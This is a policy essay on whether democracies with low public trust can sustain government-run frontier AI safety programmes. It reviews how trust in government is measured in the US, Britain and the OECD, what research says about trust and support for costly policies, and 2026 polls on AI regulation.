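# Can low-trust democracies sustain state-led frontier AI safety programmes?

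## What a state-led programme is and how distrust could stop it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models, and governments worry that the abilities that make them useful could also help someone break into computer networks or make biological and chemical weapons. In a state-led frontier AI safety programme, a government tries to measure or limit these dangers itself instead of leaving that to the companies.

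Programmes like these need public money, sometimes new law, and years of patience. In many of the democracies that might run them, citizens think poorly of their governments. *Drivers of trust over time* (OECD, 2026) found that on average 40% of adults in OECD countries, most of which are rich democracies, have high or moderately high trust in their national government. That average is a convenient threshold, so here a low-trust democracy is one where fewer than 40% of adults report such trust, and a high-trust democracy is one where more than 50% do. Countries in between belong to neither group.

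### Three kinds of programme

A public AI safety laboratory is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Compute oversight is government monitoring or control of the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI. The United States adopted a form of it in October 2022, when it began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nationalised development means building frontier AI under state ownership or direct state control. The Genesis Mission is a loose American example. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as uniting 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the national laboratories. The government directs the work but doesn't own the firms, and the aim is scientific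 discovery more than safety.

These programmes require very different amounts of trust in the state. A laboratory costs little by government standards and need not compel anyone to do anything. Compute oversight requires companies to disclose information they would rather keep private. Nationalised development requires the public to pay a great deal and accept that the state holds the technology, so distrust would probably be the greatest obstacle there.

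A programme is sustained if its money, legal powers, skilled staff and freedom to publish findings outlast the government that created it. The organisation's survival alone is too weak a test. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Carvao (2025) saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reproduces a statement that the core mission was continuing under a new name, thanks to support from both parties. Both descriptions could be true, so the test is whether the money, powers, staff and publications continued.

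### Trust and three things people mistake for it

Trust in government is a person's belief that the government will act as they would rightly expect. The political scientists Citrin and Stoker stress in a 2018 review of survey research that trust always takes the form "A trusts B to do X". Someone may therefore trust a government to deliver the post but not to supervise a technology it barely understands. The OECD finds that people trust the civil service, the courts and the police more than they trust the national government, so a laboratory of civil servants may start with more public trust than the cabinet that funds it.

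Citrin and Stoker also distinguish mistrust, which is doubt, from distrust, which is a settled belief that the other party is untrustworthy. Seeing a laboratory do honest work for five years might win over someone who doubts it, but probably not someone who distrusts it. Most surveys cannot separate the two attitudes, so a low trust score may reflect either.

Trust in other people is separate from trust in government. The two move together over the long run, but Citrin and Stoker report that trust in other people fluctuates less and cannot account for the sharp falls in political trust in several countries. This matters when comparing countries, because if a programme does well where strangers generally trust each other, the reason may be that trust rather than people's views of their government.

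An institution is trustworthy if it deserves trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that polls cannot reveal this, because they record attitudes, which need not follow evidence. Her examples are the professional investors who handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff and the parents who refused the measles vaccine out of a mistaken fear. Trustworthiness is also much harder to study than trust, since those who lack it have good reason to hide that. A programme's collapse under public suspicion is therefore not always a loss. If a government used its AI laboratory to punish companies it disliked, distrust would be the right response. Kołczyńska goes further in *Does political trust strengthen democracy?*, suggesting that rising trust may sometimes contribute to a democracy's decline.

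State capacity, finally, is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, through staff, money, skill and law. It is the concept people most often confuse with trust. The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) is typical. The institute, which favours rapid adoption of AI, argues from low trust to citizens' doubts that governments are capable enough, and from there to the need for a more capable state. That may be good advice, but citizens' doubts about capacity are still opinions, and an unpopular government can have excellent engineers.

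### Six places where distrust could act

O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, retells Confucius's advice that a ruler who cannot keep all three of weapons, food and trust should give up weapons first and food next, but hold on to trust. *The macro-consequences of political trust* (2026) reports that political scientists commonly expect low trust to lead to worse democratic government and perhaps to the breakdown of the regime. Claims this broad are hard to apply to a laboratory that tests AI models. Distrust can stop such a laboratory only by changing what some particular person does, which might happen at six points.

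1. Voters withhold support. The theory, which Citrin and Stoker credit mainly to the political scientists Hetherington and Rudolph, is that people use trust as a shortcut. When a policy asks them to accept a risk or a sacrifice, they back it only if they trust the government to deliver the benefit. AI safety fits this uncomfortably well, since taxpayers bear the cost now and the benefit is a disaster that does not happen. The step holds if, among people of the same party with similar views on AI, those with less trust oppose a named programme more, and if the gap widens as the programme costs them more. It fails if they support the programme just as often. That could easily happen, for instance if they distrust AI companies even more than they distrust ministers.

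2. Legislators withhold money or law. They may read their voters' distrust as a warning, or they may themselves distrust the ministers who would spend the money. Here the evidence lies in votes, budget lines and records of debate. Cuts and stalled bills should follow falls in trust, and members should give distrust as a reason. Budgets that grow while trust stays low would count against the step. Events may also matter more than mood: Hürriyet Daily News, in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, reported an extra £120 million for AISI in October 2026, after security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

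3. Firms and experts do not cooperate. The renamed American body, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), relies on voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the web page of the standards agency that houses it. A company that fears leaks or political misuse can stay away, and an engineer can turn down the job. Surveys of the general public are nearly useless on this point, because the people who matter are a small number of executives and scientists. Their stated reasons for refusing would be better evidence, and better still would be a change of heart once the law bound the government to keep their secrets. If firms cooperate at some real cost to themselves with a government that the public distrusts, then public distrust has not spread to them.

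4. Officials deliver the project badly. The likeliest route runs through controls. Legislators answer a suspicious public with extra audits, approvals and reporting rules, and officials then spend their days on those. O'Neill thinks some accountability systems do get in the way of the work they exist to check. One would confirm the step by tracing particular delays to particular safeguards that suspicion produced. If similar projects in high-trust countries run just as late and just as far over budget, distrust is probably not the reason.

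5. The public disbelieves the findings. An experiment could test this directly: show people the same result about the same model and attribute it to a government laboratory, a university or a company. If people with low trust discount only the government's version, the step holds. If they treat the three alike, or judge the laboratory on its own record, it does not. Even real disbelief may do little harm when the audience is a company that has to repair its model. It would do a lot of harm if ministers needed the finding to justify an unpopular ban.

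6. The next government abolishes the programme. Distrustful citizens are more inclined to vote against whoever is in office, a pattern Citrin and Stoker describe as consistently confirmed, so low trust may bring more changes of government and with them more chances of abolition. Incoming ministers may also see the programme as the creature of people their own supporters never trusted. The test is what happens at handovers. Programmes should die more often at handovers in low-trust countries and periods than in high-trust ones. Similar rates of survival would refute the step.

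Some steps matter only if others follow, while others could harm a programme on their own. Hostile voters change nothing unless legislators listen to them or a new government acts for them, so a survey that confirms the first step does not establish the second or sixth. But a company's refusal could cripple a laboratory that voters have never heard of. Small effects could also add up. A programme with a 95% chance of getting through each of six independent steps has a 74% chance of getting through them all, and at 90% per step the total falls to 53%. These figures are only an illustration, and real steps are not independent, but they show how distrust could matter a good deal without being decisive at any one step.

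### Rival explanations

Programmes also fail for reasons that have little to do with trust. Party polarisation is perhaps the most serious rival explanation in the American case. Citrin and Stoker found that supporters of the party out of power had almost no trust left in government, whichever party that was. If polarisation is the cause, a new government would close an AI laboratory because the other party founded it, even in a country with respectable average trust. Programmes should then survive handovers if they have founders in both parties, but not if they have founders in only one.

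Weak state capacity would cause a different kind of failure, with unfilled posts, missed deadlines and tests that the companies' engineers do not take seriously. These problems can arise even when the public supports the government. For example, a government that pays scientists a fraction of what AI companies pay will struggle to hire them.

Industry lobbying is a third possible cause. AI companies have a large and concentrated stake in the rules, and a laboratory that depends on them for access to their models has reason to keep them happy. If lobbying is the cause, laws should be weakest on the points companies objected to, in high-trust countries as well as low-trust ones. CAISI's remit is consistent with lobbying. NIST describes the centre as industry's primary point of contact in the US government and gives it the job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.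 But a government that sincerely believed in light regulation would have written the same remit without any lobbying, so the text alone cannot show which was the cause.

A government may lack a state-led programme just because it does not want one. This is the simplest alternative to distrust as an explanation, and people looking for deeper causes tend to overlook it. On 29 September 2026 six US companies signed a set of voluntary safety commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A government's preference for self-policing is a choice that can be expected to change with the next election, whether or not trust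 changes.

The rival explanations can still involve distrust. Citrin and Stoker mention research on politicians who advance their agendas by harnessing or feeding public mistrust. If a party wins office by running against the bureaucracy and then closes a laboratory, the party's own wishes are the immediate cause, but distrust made those wishes useful for winning votes.

### Why a correlation would not settle it

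If a comparison of the world's democracies found that the high-trust ones had kept their AI laboratories and the low-trust ones had lost theirs, the result would fit every explanation above.

Failed programmes may produce distrust rather than result from it. Citrin and Stoker cite a 2005 study by Ahmed and Braithwaite in which bad experiences with a government student loan scheme made people view unrelated policies less favourably. Distrust and failure may also have a common cause. Citrin and Stoker call polarisation a prime suspect in the long decline of American trust, and polarisation could close a laboratory even without distrust. Weak state capacity could be another common cause. The OECD finds that changes in trust go along with changes in how reliable and responsive people think their government is on complex decisions, so an incompetent state could both lose the public's trust and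 run its AI programme badly.

Another difficulty is the small sample. Citrin and Stoker complain that studies of whole societies have too many possible explanations and too few cases, and public AI laboratories are especially few and new, the oldest dating from 2023. Finding no correlation would not show that distrust is harmless either, because a very capable government might overcome the handicap of low trust, which would then not appear in the totals.

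Cases are informative when the explanations imply different outcomes. A country with low trust and a strong civil service helps separate the effect of trust from that of state capacity. A change of government that leaves trust unchanged shows the effect of the new government's wishes, and a collapse of trust while one party stays in power shows the effect of trust. It also helps to compare two programmes under the same government when only one needs the public to take part. If distrust is the cause, it should harm a vaccination campaign, which depends on millions of people turning up, far more than a model-testing laboratory, which depends on a handful of companies.

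## How trust in government is measured and how it has changed since 1958

Comparisons of high-trust and low-trust periods rely on surveys, and the results depend on the question asked. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center finding that 17% of Americans trusted the federal government in September 2025. Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* (2025) reports that in the same month 38% trusted it to handle domestic problems and 45% trusted it on international ones. Someone who saw only one of these figures could badly misjudge how much suspicion a government programme would face.

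### The American question

The 17% figure belongs to a series that began in 1958, when the National Election Study, an academic survey of American voters, first asked people how much of the time they "can trust the government in Washington to do what is right". Our World in Data's *Public trust in the United States government* (2026) lists four possible answers. "Just about always" and "most of the time" count as trusting, while "only some of the time" and "never" do not. The trust figure is the combined share of people who give either of the trusting answers.

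Many people outside that total are not hostile to the government. Of the 1,514 adults asked the question in June 2026 for the Marquette Law School Poll (2026), 18% trusted the government always or most of the time, 63% only some of the time, and 19% never. The closest answer for someone who thinks Washington gets things right about half the time is "only some of the time", which counts as not trusting. The 63% who gave that answer probably include people on both sides of Citrin and Stoker's line between doubt and settled distrust.

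The wording of the answer options also matters. Napolitan News Service (2026) asks registered voters nearly the same question, but its lowest option is "rarely or never", which 31% chose in May 2026. Days later, Marquette found that only 21% of adults answered "never". The share who trust the government always or most of the time was much closer, at 24% for Napolitan and 22% for Marquette, so this headline figure is more reliable than any estimate of outright distrust.

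To build a long record, Pew combines its own polls with those of the National Election Study, Gallup, CNN, ABC with the *Washington Post*, and CBS with the *New York Times*. From 1976 to February 2025, it smooths the trend line by averaging each poll with the ones immediately before and after it. The May 2024 poll found 22%, for example, but the trend line shows 18% because the polls before and after it found 16% and 17%.

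Smoothing is sensible because pollsters often disagree. In October 2008 CBS and the *New York Times* put trust at 17%, while the National Election Study, in a survey dated two days later, put it at 31%. But smoothing is misleading when opinion jumps. A poll in January 2001 put trust at 31%, and the next in the series, a Gallup poll taken soon after the 11 September attacks, put it at 60%. The trend line therefore shows 44% for January, as if trust had begun to rise months before the attacks. Individual polls are a better guide to how an event affected trust.

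### From 73% to 17%

In 1958, 73% of Americans trusted the government always or most of the time. The figure peaked at 77% in 1964, then fell to 62% in 1968, 53% in October 1972, 36% in December 1974 and 25% in October 1980. Bell attributes the fall to the escalation of the Vietnam War, the Watergate scandal and a worsening economy. Watergate explains less of the fall than is popularly believed, because 24 of the 41 points lost between 1964 and 1974 had gone by October 1972, when few voters yet saw the burglary as a presidential scandal.

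Trust recovered to 49% in one poll of November 1986, sank to 17% in June 1994, and rose again as the economy grew in the late 1990s. It surged to 60% in October 2001, and Bell attributes the fall that followed to the Iraq War and the financial crisis. Gallup's polls in the series suggest that the surge was already fading, with trust at 46% in September 2002, half a year before the invasion of Iraq, and 30% by June 2005. Prosperity does not reliably restore trust. Unemployment fell for most of the 2010s, but Pew still found only 17% in March 2019.

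The smoothed line has stayed below 30% since the start of 2007. "Falling trust" describes the United States from 1964 to 1980 and from 2001 to 2011 better than it does in the AI era, when trust has been low but fairly flat. Pew's reading was 16% in June 2023, before the US AI Safety Institute existed, and 17% in September 2025, after the government had renamed it. A collapse in overall trust therefore did not cause the changes to the institute between those dates.

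Polls from 2026 give conflicting evidence on whether trust was unusually low that year. The four Marquette polls from January to June ranged from 18% to 22%, close to the pollster's average of 20.5% since 2021. Fox News reported 25% in June, the lowest in its own polling. In October, *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reported record lows on Gallup's measures of trust in the government's handling of domestic and international problems, and in all three of its branches. Trust on domestic problems must therefore have been no higher than the 38% recorded in 2025.

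### The president's party

Trust in government differs greatly between the president's supporters and opponents, which national totals do not show. The table gives individual polls from Pew's series. The party figures include independents who lean towards a party.

| Poll | All adults | President's party | Other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1958 | 73% | 79% (Republicans) | 71% |
| October 1964 | 77% | 80% (Democrats) | 73% |
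| October 1972 | 53% | 62% (Republicans) | 48% |
| December 1974 | 36% | 38% (Republicans) | 36% |
| November 1986 | 49% | 63% (Republicans) | 37% |
| June 1994 | 17% | 23% (Democrats) | 11% |
| October 2001 (Gallup) | 60% | 68% (Republicans) | 52% |
| May 2024 | 22% | 35% (Democrats) | 11% |
| September 2025 | 17% | 26% (Republicans) | 9% |

Between the last two rows, Republicans replaced Democrats as the more trusting party. Democrats' trust fell from 35% to 9%, the lowest ever for that party, while Republicans' rose from 11% to 26%, and overall trust moved only five points. Marquette polls found the same switch around the inauguration. In December 2024, 28% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans trusted the government. By early February 2025, within about three weeks of the inauguration, the figures were 10% and 23%. Few people could have noticed any difference in their dealings with federal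 agencies by then, so respondents were reacting to the new president or to his first decisions.

Gallup found even larger swings when it asked whether people had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in a particular branch or task. Republicans' trust in the executive branch rose by 83 points in a year, to 92%, while Democrats' stood at 4%. Averaged across five measures, trust was 35 points lower in the current decade than in the 1970s among opponents of the president's party, 26 points lower among independents and only six points lower among the party's supporters. On domestic problems, supporters' trust was 71%, almost the same as half a century earlier, while opponents' trust had fallen from 54% to 18%. Gallup concluded that trust has become dependent on which party governs, rather than vanished.

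Gallup's series shows only part of the change because it begins in 1972, after much of the fall recorded by the older question. On that question, 80% of Democrats trusted the government in 1964, under a Democratic president. Among Republicans under a Republican president, the share was 63% in 1986 and only 26% in 2025. So trust has also fallen within the president's own party, at least on the question about doing what is right most of the time. A Republican can have a fair amount of trust in the president's handling of the economy and still think the federal government does what is right only some of the time.

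A decline in overall trust can therefore mean that everyone trusts the government less, or that the president's opponents have stopped trusting it while their party is out of power. Both have happened since the 1970s. Because of the second pattern, when the presidency changes parties, people who trusted the government running a public AI laboratory may become the most suspicious of it, even if the national average stays about the same.

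### Doubt about the system or dislike of those in office

Political scientists were already debating what the survey answers meant while trust was still falling. In *Political Issues and Trust in Government* (1974), Arthur Miller studied election surveys from 1964 to 1970 and found distrust at both ends of major policy disputes. People who wanted the United States out of Vietnam and people who wanted a tougher war both trusted Washington less than people near the middle did. Because both parties offered centrist policies, replacing one with the other would satisfy neither group. Miller feared that such discontent would eventually turn against the political system.

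Jack Citrin, who later wrote the 2018 review with Stoker, replied in the same journal that year. Many people who gave cynical answers also said they were proud of the American form of government, and cynics took part in politics about as much as everyone else. Citrin thought the question mostly measured dislike of whoever was in office, along with some cynicism that people expressed because it was fashionable. On this view, trust falls when the government does badly and recovers when it does well.

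The recoveries in trust favour Citrin's view. In a 1986 article, Citrin and Donald Green tied the rise in trust under Ronald Reagan partly to how people saw him as a leader. The leap after September 2001 is also hard to explain if half the country had turned against the system. *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026) cites a Gallup figure of 42% for trust in people who hold or seek public office, one percentage point higher than in 2025, even as trust in the branches of government hit record lows. People who had given up on politics altogether would presumably distrust the candidates of both parties. These figures seem more consistent with people distrusting the other side's politicians but keeping some trust in their own.

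Other evidence supports Miller. Trust has never returned to anything near its 1964 level, although voters have changed the party in the White House many times. Marc Hetherington showed in 1998 that distrust of government lowers people's opinion of the sitting president, as well as the reverse. Gallup has found that Americans' trust in one another's judgement under the democratic system has fallen by 27 to 31 points since the 1970s among Republicans, Democrats and independents alike, a shared loss that elections have not reversed. Scribner reports that this trust was down to 51% by 2026.

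Answers to the trust question evidently reflect both feelings about those in office and doubts about the whole system, in proportions that shift over time. Most of the short-term movement comes from feelings about those in office. An AI laboratory at some distance from the president or prime minister might therefore escape part of the hostility directed at them, but distance would help much less with people who doubt the whole system.

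### The British question

Since 1986, the National Centre for Social Research's British Social Attitudes survey has asked how much people trust British governments "of any party" to place the needs of the nation above the interests of their own party. The answer options resemble the American ones, and analysts again add up "just about always" and "most of the time". The total was 38% in 1986 and 16% in 2000. In the autumn of 2024 it was 12%, then the lowest on record, although the country had changed its government a few months before.

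Because the question covers governments of any party, a low score is harder to dismiss as dislike of the current cabinet, although respondents may still have current ministers in mind. The question is also demanding, because someone could think a government competent and honest but still expect it to put party first quite often.

### The OECD's scale

People taking the OECD survey rate their trust in the national government from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The OECD counts answers from 0 to 4 as low or no trust, 5 as neutral, and 6 to 10 as high or moderately high trust. In 2025, 40% had high or moderately high trust, 43% had low or no trust, 15% were neutral and 1% did not know. These figures are averages across 33 countries, with each country counted equally regardless of population.

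In most of those countries, the polling company Ipsos ran the survey online with quota samples, accepting willing participants until the group resembled the adult population on chosen characteristics. This method is cheap and makes countries easier to compare, but it misses people who would never join such a survey, and they may well trust government more or less than those who do.

Average trust has barely changed. Among the 29 countries that took part in both 2023 and 2025, the share of people with high or moderately high trust went from 40.0% to 40.7%, and the share with low or no trust from 43.3% to 43.2%. In the 18 countries with figures for all three rounds, the share with high or moderately high trust was 43.2% in 2021, 40.8% in 2023 and 42.7% in 2025. OECD researchers suspect that the pandemic raised the 2021 figure.

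Trust in individual countries is much less steady. South Korea rose from 37% to 51% in two years, moving from low-trust to high-trust on this report's thresholds, and France fell from 34% to 22%. These labels therefore describe a country at a particular date and are weak evidence of its national character.

Translation can also affect the figures. In 2021, so many people in Japan gave neutral answers or none that the OECD replaced the word for central government with a phrase closer to "national administrative bodies". Reported trust in Japan was 22 points higher in 2025, but it is unclear how much of that rise came from the new wording.

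### Civil servants, courts and police

The 2025 OECD averages for high or moderately high trust were 66% for the armed forces, 63% for the police, 54% for the courts, 46% for local government and 45% for the civil service. The national government averaged 40%, parliaments 37% and political parties 26%. The OECD does not find this order alarming. Citizens of a democracy have reason to be more sceptical of institutions where politicians compete than of those that keep order or provide services.

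Trust in civil servants is the most relevant measure for a public AI laboratory, but it is a limited guide. It averages only five points higher than trust in the government. It also seems to depend partly on everyday experience, since people who are satisfied with administrative services are more likely to trust the civil service. A laboratory that tests AI models would not provide such services to the public, so it may not earn the same trust.

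In Britain, trust in the civil service fell from 45% in 2023 to 39% in 2025, while trust in the government rose from 29% to 33%, narrowing the gap from 16 points to six. Some of that change may come from the method, because the Office for National Statistics ran the British survey in 2023 and Ipsos ran it in 2025.

Americans also trust their state and local governments more than the federal government. In September 2025, Gallup found that 65% trusted their local government and 59% their state government. Party matters less at these levels, partly because many local governments are nonpartisan and partly because Republican-run and Democratic-run states offset each other in the national average.

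The Marquette poll of June 2026 asked about confidence in 18 institutions, including federal bodies. The Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether medicines are safe enough to sell, is the closest on the list to a technical safety laboratory. Only 26% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in it, and 34% had very little or none, a net score of minus 8. The executive branch as a whole scored minus 30. Republicans and Democrats nearly agreed about the agency, at minus 9 and minus 5, but were 65 points apart on the executive branch. A technical agency can evidently have low public confidence without dividing the parties.

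General distrust of government still affects how people view the agency. Its net score was plus 39 among those who trust the federal government always or most of the time, and minus 42 among those who never do. In the same poll, companies developing AI had a net score of minus 47, lower than that of Congress. Even people who never trust the government gave these companies a net score of minus 74, well below the agency's.

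Trust also depends on the task. In an OECD survey, 42% of people thought their government was likely to regulate new technologies such as AI appropriately. That is close to the 40% who trust the national government in general, but well below the 51% who expected institutions to be ready to protect lives in a large-scale emergency.

### Why 17% and 40% do not compare

The American 17% and the OECD's 40% do not show that Americans have less than half the normal level of trust, because the figures come from different questions. The American question is about how often the government does right, and it has no midpoint. The OECD question is about how much a person trusts the government on a scale of 0 to 10, and the OECD sets aside those who answer 5. The United States is not among the 33 countries that the OECD lists as taking part in 2025, so no American answer to the OECD question exists for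 that round.

This matters for the United States because so many Americans give the middle answer, "only some of the time". In the June 2026 Marquette poll, 18% trusted the government always or most of the time. Suppose all of them would have answered 6 or more on the OECD scale. If about a third of the middle group would have done the same, the American total would be roughly 40%, the OECD average. If none of them would have, it would be 18%. Nobody knows the true share for the middle group.

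Pollsters have asked both kinds of question in Britain, so the results can be compared. About 12% of British adults gave a trusting answer to the British Social Attitudes question in 2024, and 33% gave one on the OECD scale in 2025. Different pollsters ran the surveys a year apart, but trust is unlikely to have nearly tripled in that time. Compared with the American 17%, the 33% figure would make Britain look far more trusting than the United States, while the 12% figure would make it look less trusting.

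It is safer to follow each series over time, and to compare countries only when their people answered the same question. Classifying the United States as a low-trust or high-trust democracy is therefore a matter of judgement. Gallup's questions are the closest in form to the OECD's because they ask how much trust people have. By Gallup's measure, trust was 38% on domestic problems and 45% on international ones in 2025, and both fell to record lows the following year. On that evidence, the United States is probably a low-trust democracy, though by a narrower margin than the 17% figure suggests.

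## Whether people who distrust government oppose its programmes

Only 18% of Americans trusted the federal government always or most of the time in Marquette's June 2026 poll, but 81% of adults in another national poll that month wanted it to have the power to block an AI system found to pose a risk. Many people who distrust the government therefore still want it to act. Research on political trust helps explain why people hold both attitudes, and why support might fall if the programme required sacrifices from voters.

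### Trust and sacrifice

Marc Hetherington, one of the political scientists behind the idea that people use trust as a shortcut, made the best-known case for trust's importance in his 2005 book *Why Trust Matters*. He argued that declining trust played the central role in the retreat of progressive policy in the United States. On his account, this could happen without Americans becoming more conservative. Someone may want better schools for poor children and still oppose the tax that would pay for them because she doesn't expect the money to reach classrooms.

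Trust matters less when people receive the benefit themselves, and soon, because they can see whether it has arrived. Pensioners know whether they have been paid, but taxpayers who fund a benefit for other people, or one due in 20 years, have to trust the government to deliver it.

Devine (2024), in *Does Political Trust Matter?*, calls this the cost hypothesis and divides the costs into two kinds. Material costs are things like higher taxes with little in return. Ideological costs fall on people who have to accept something against their principles, such as a believer in small government who is asked to back a new agency. The related salience hypothesis is that trust affects people's views only on policies they care about. Trust should therefore matter most for someone who would pay more tax, dislikes public spending on principle and cares about the issue.

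By this reasoning, distrust should hardly affect support for a public AI safety laboratory, since even AISI's extra £120 million comes to less than £2 per resident. Companies bear most of the direct costs of compute oversight. Only nationalised development would impose both kinds of cost on voters.

Delay makes the problem worse. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 1% chance each year that politicians will abandon a programme or spend its money on something else. To that voter, the programme has a 95% chance of lasting five years as promised and a 67% chance of lasting 40. For a voter who puts the yearly risk at 5%, the chances are 77% and 13%. The two voters could agree about next year's road repairs but disagree about a programme that pays off in a generation.

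### Paying now for benefits later

Jacobs and Matthews (2008), in *Does Timing Matter?*, tested the effect of delay. In February 2008 they surveyed 1,067 American adults online about Social Security, the federal pension programme. Everyone read a short briefing on a reform that would immediately raise taxes and cut benefits a little, to avoid much larger tax rises and cuts later. The researchers randomly varied some details, most importantly when the problem would arrive and the reform would start to help, which was in five, ten or 40 years.

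Most people disliked the reform regardless of when its benefits would arrive. Average support was 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among people who read about benefits of the same size, support was 0.10 higher when the benefits were five years away than when they were 40 years away.

One kind of distrust, the belief that government wastes a lot of tax money, seemed to explain much of that gap. Among people who held this belief, willingness to pay for the reform was 18.4 points lower on a 100-point scale when the benefits were 40 years away than when they were five years away. Among everyone else, the delay had no detectable effect. The standard American set of trust questions, taken as a whole, did not predict how much people minded the delay, and neither did beliefs about whether politicians are crooked or whether government serves special interests.

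The 18.4-point figure deserves some suspicion because it is the largest result from several analyses. It uses one of three questions about trust and one of three about support, and it covers only people who had read no assurance that the reform would work. When the researchers combined all three support questions, the difference was in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance. They had a reason for each restriction. The question about willingness to pay, for example, draws attention to the cost. But a researcher who looks at enough subgroups will find some large differences by chance.

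Even the more trusting group was not very trusting. Only 19 people thought the government does not waste very much, so the researchers combined them with the people who thought it wastes some. If the result is right, a government can win support for long-term sacrifice from voters who think its waste is moderate.

The researchers interviewed more people in the summer of 2008 and published the experiment as *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012). They again concluded that people discounted distant benefits largely because they were unsure whether the policy would work and whether politicians would stick to it. They found little sign of plain impatience. Other researchers later ran an experiment on policies whose rewards arrive only after several elections, and found that political trust did not affect how much the wait put people off. The link between trust and patience is therefore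 plausible but far from established.

### Who handles the money

Further experiments kept the policy the same but varied the institution in charge. *Why citizens don’t like paying for public goods* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2015) describes three, all conducted online with representative samples of voting-age Americans. In the first, everyone considered a rise of a few cents a gallon in the petrol tax to repair roads and bridges, and the researchers randomly chose which body the proposal put in charge of the work. Support was a third higher (as 40% is a third higher than 30%) for local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers, a military body that builds public works, than for Congress. The researchers traced the difference to how far people believed that each body would keep its promises.

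Conservatives reacted most. Their support for the tax doubled when they read that local governments, rather than Congress, would oversee highway repairs. Many of them evidently wanted the roads repaired but objected to Congress overseeing the work.

The other two experiments varied the rules for spending the money. People were more willing to pay when the tax went into a separate fund that the government could use only for the stated purpose. This worked for goods as different as environmental protection and border control. Giving the budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to reassure people.

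Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, explain such results through agency loss, where officials use public money for their own ends, and time inconsistency, where a promise that suits politicians today does not suit whoever holds office later. In theory, independent officials should reduce time inconsistency because they do not need to win elections, but participants in the experiment were not persuaded.

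They cannot have objected to all unelected bodies, because the Army Corps is also unelected and did well. Perhaps they gave credit to an organisation they associated with finished work, but not to independence in the abstract. If so, a new AI laboratory would gain little public support from its independence until it had a reputation of its own, and distance from the president or prime minister would protect it from their unpopularity less than hoped.

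### How large the effect is

One experiment on pensions and three on other public goods cannot show how much trust matters in general. Devine pooled 329 estimates from 61 studies, published between 1995 and 2022, that used political trust to predict outcomes such as voting or support for a policy. The studies measured trust in different ways, so Devine converted every estimate to a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 where 0 means no relationship.

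The average effect size was 0.08. It was 0.09 for support for environmental policy and for more generous immigration policy, and about 0.06 for public spending. The largest, 0.13, was for behaviour and attitudes during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments asked people to change their conduct.

Suppose half the people in a country trust the government and half support some policy. A correlation of 0.08 would put support at 54% among those who trust the government and 46% among those who do not. If trust caused the whole difference, a fall in the trusting share from 60% to 40% would cut total support by less than two points. Few programmes would survive or fail because of a change that small. Devine calls such relationships small to moderate, and notes that they are about as large as the effects of terrorist attacks on political attitudes, or slightly smaller.

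The true effect could be smaller still. Journals tend to publish striking results, and Devine thinks this may have inflated the figures for spending and the environment. About 77% of the data came from studies that compared different people at a single time, where people's opinions of a policy may affect their trust in government as well as the reverse.

The 0.08 average may also be too low for the programmes that matter most here. It combines policies that involve personal sacrifice with policies that don't, and the cost hypothesis predicts that the effect is concentrated in those that do. Devine had too few studies to test this. Almost none of the surveys separated people who merely lacked trust from people with a settled distrust, so the average could also hide a strong effect among the distrustful.

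### What Americans want done about AI

The AI polls of 2026 show that the public wants government to act but doubts the people who would be doing it. AP-NORC, the joint polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 American adults in late September (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In that survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

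Only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI. When AP-NORC asked which party would do a better job, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither.

The figure of 81% support for federal power to block a risky system comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. It also found that 89% favoured making AI companies publish their safety test results, and that the same share favoured independent reviews before companies deploy their most powerful systems.

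Verasight did not ask about trust in government, but 18% of respondents in Marquette's poll trusted it. Suppose the same share of Verasight's respondents did, and all of them backed the power to block AI systems. Even then, about three-quarters of those who did not trust the government (63 of every 82) must have backed it for total support to reach 81%.

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found 83% support among Democrats and 80% among Republicans under a Republican president, although only 9% of Democrats had trusted the government in Pew's poll the previous September. Pew has also found that, across policy in general, Americans have continued to want a large role for government through decades of distrust. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 ranked the United States last among the countries it compared on people's trust in their own government to regulate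 AI. Support for regulation can therefore be high where trust in the regulator is low.

Verasight found 19% opposed to the power to block systems, and 19% of Marquette's respondents said they never trusted the government. The match may be a coincidence, but the published results do not rule out that most of the opposition came from people who never trust the government.

The wording also made agreement easy. The question described a system already found to pose a risk, and respondents could only support or oppose the power. When Verasight offered "not sure" as an answer, many chose it. In disputes over AI safety, 49% thought the government should generally have the final say, 15% preferred the companies, and 35% were unsure. Asked about a dispute then under way between the government and Anthropic over a new model, 30% trusted the government more to judge whether the model was safe, 14% trusted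 Anthropic more, and 56% said they did not know enough to answer.

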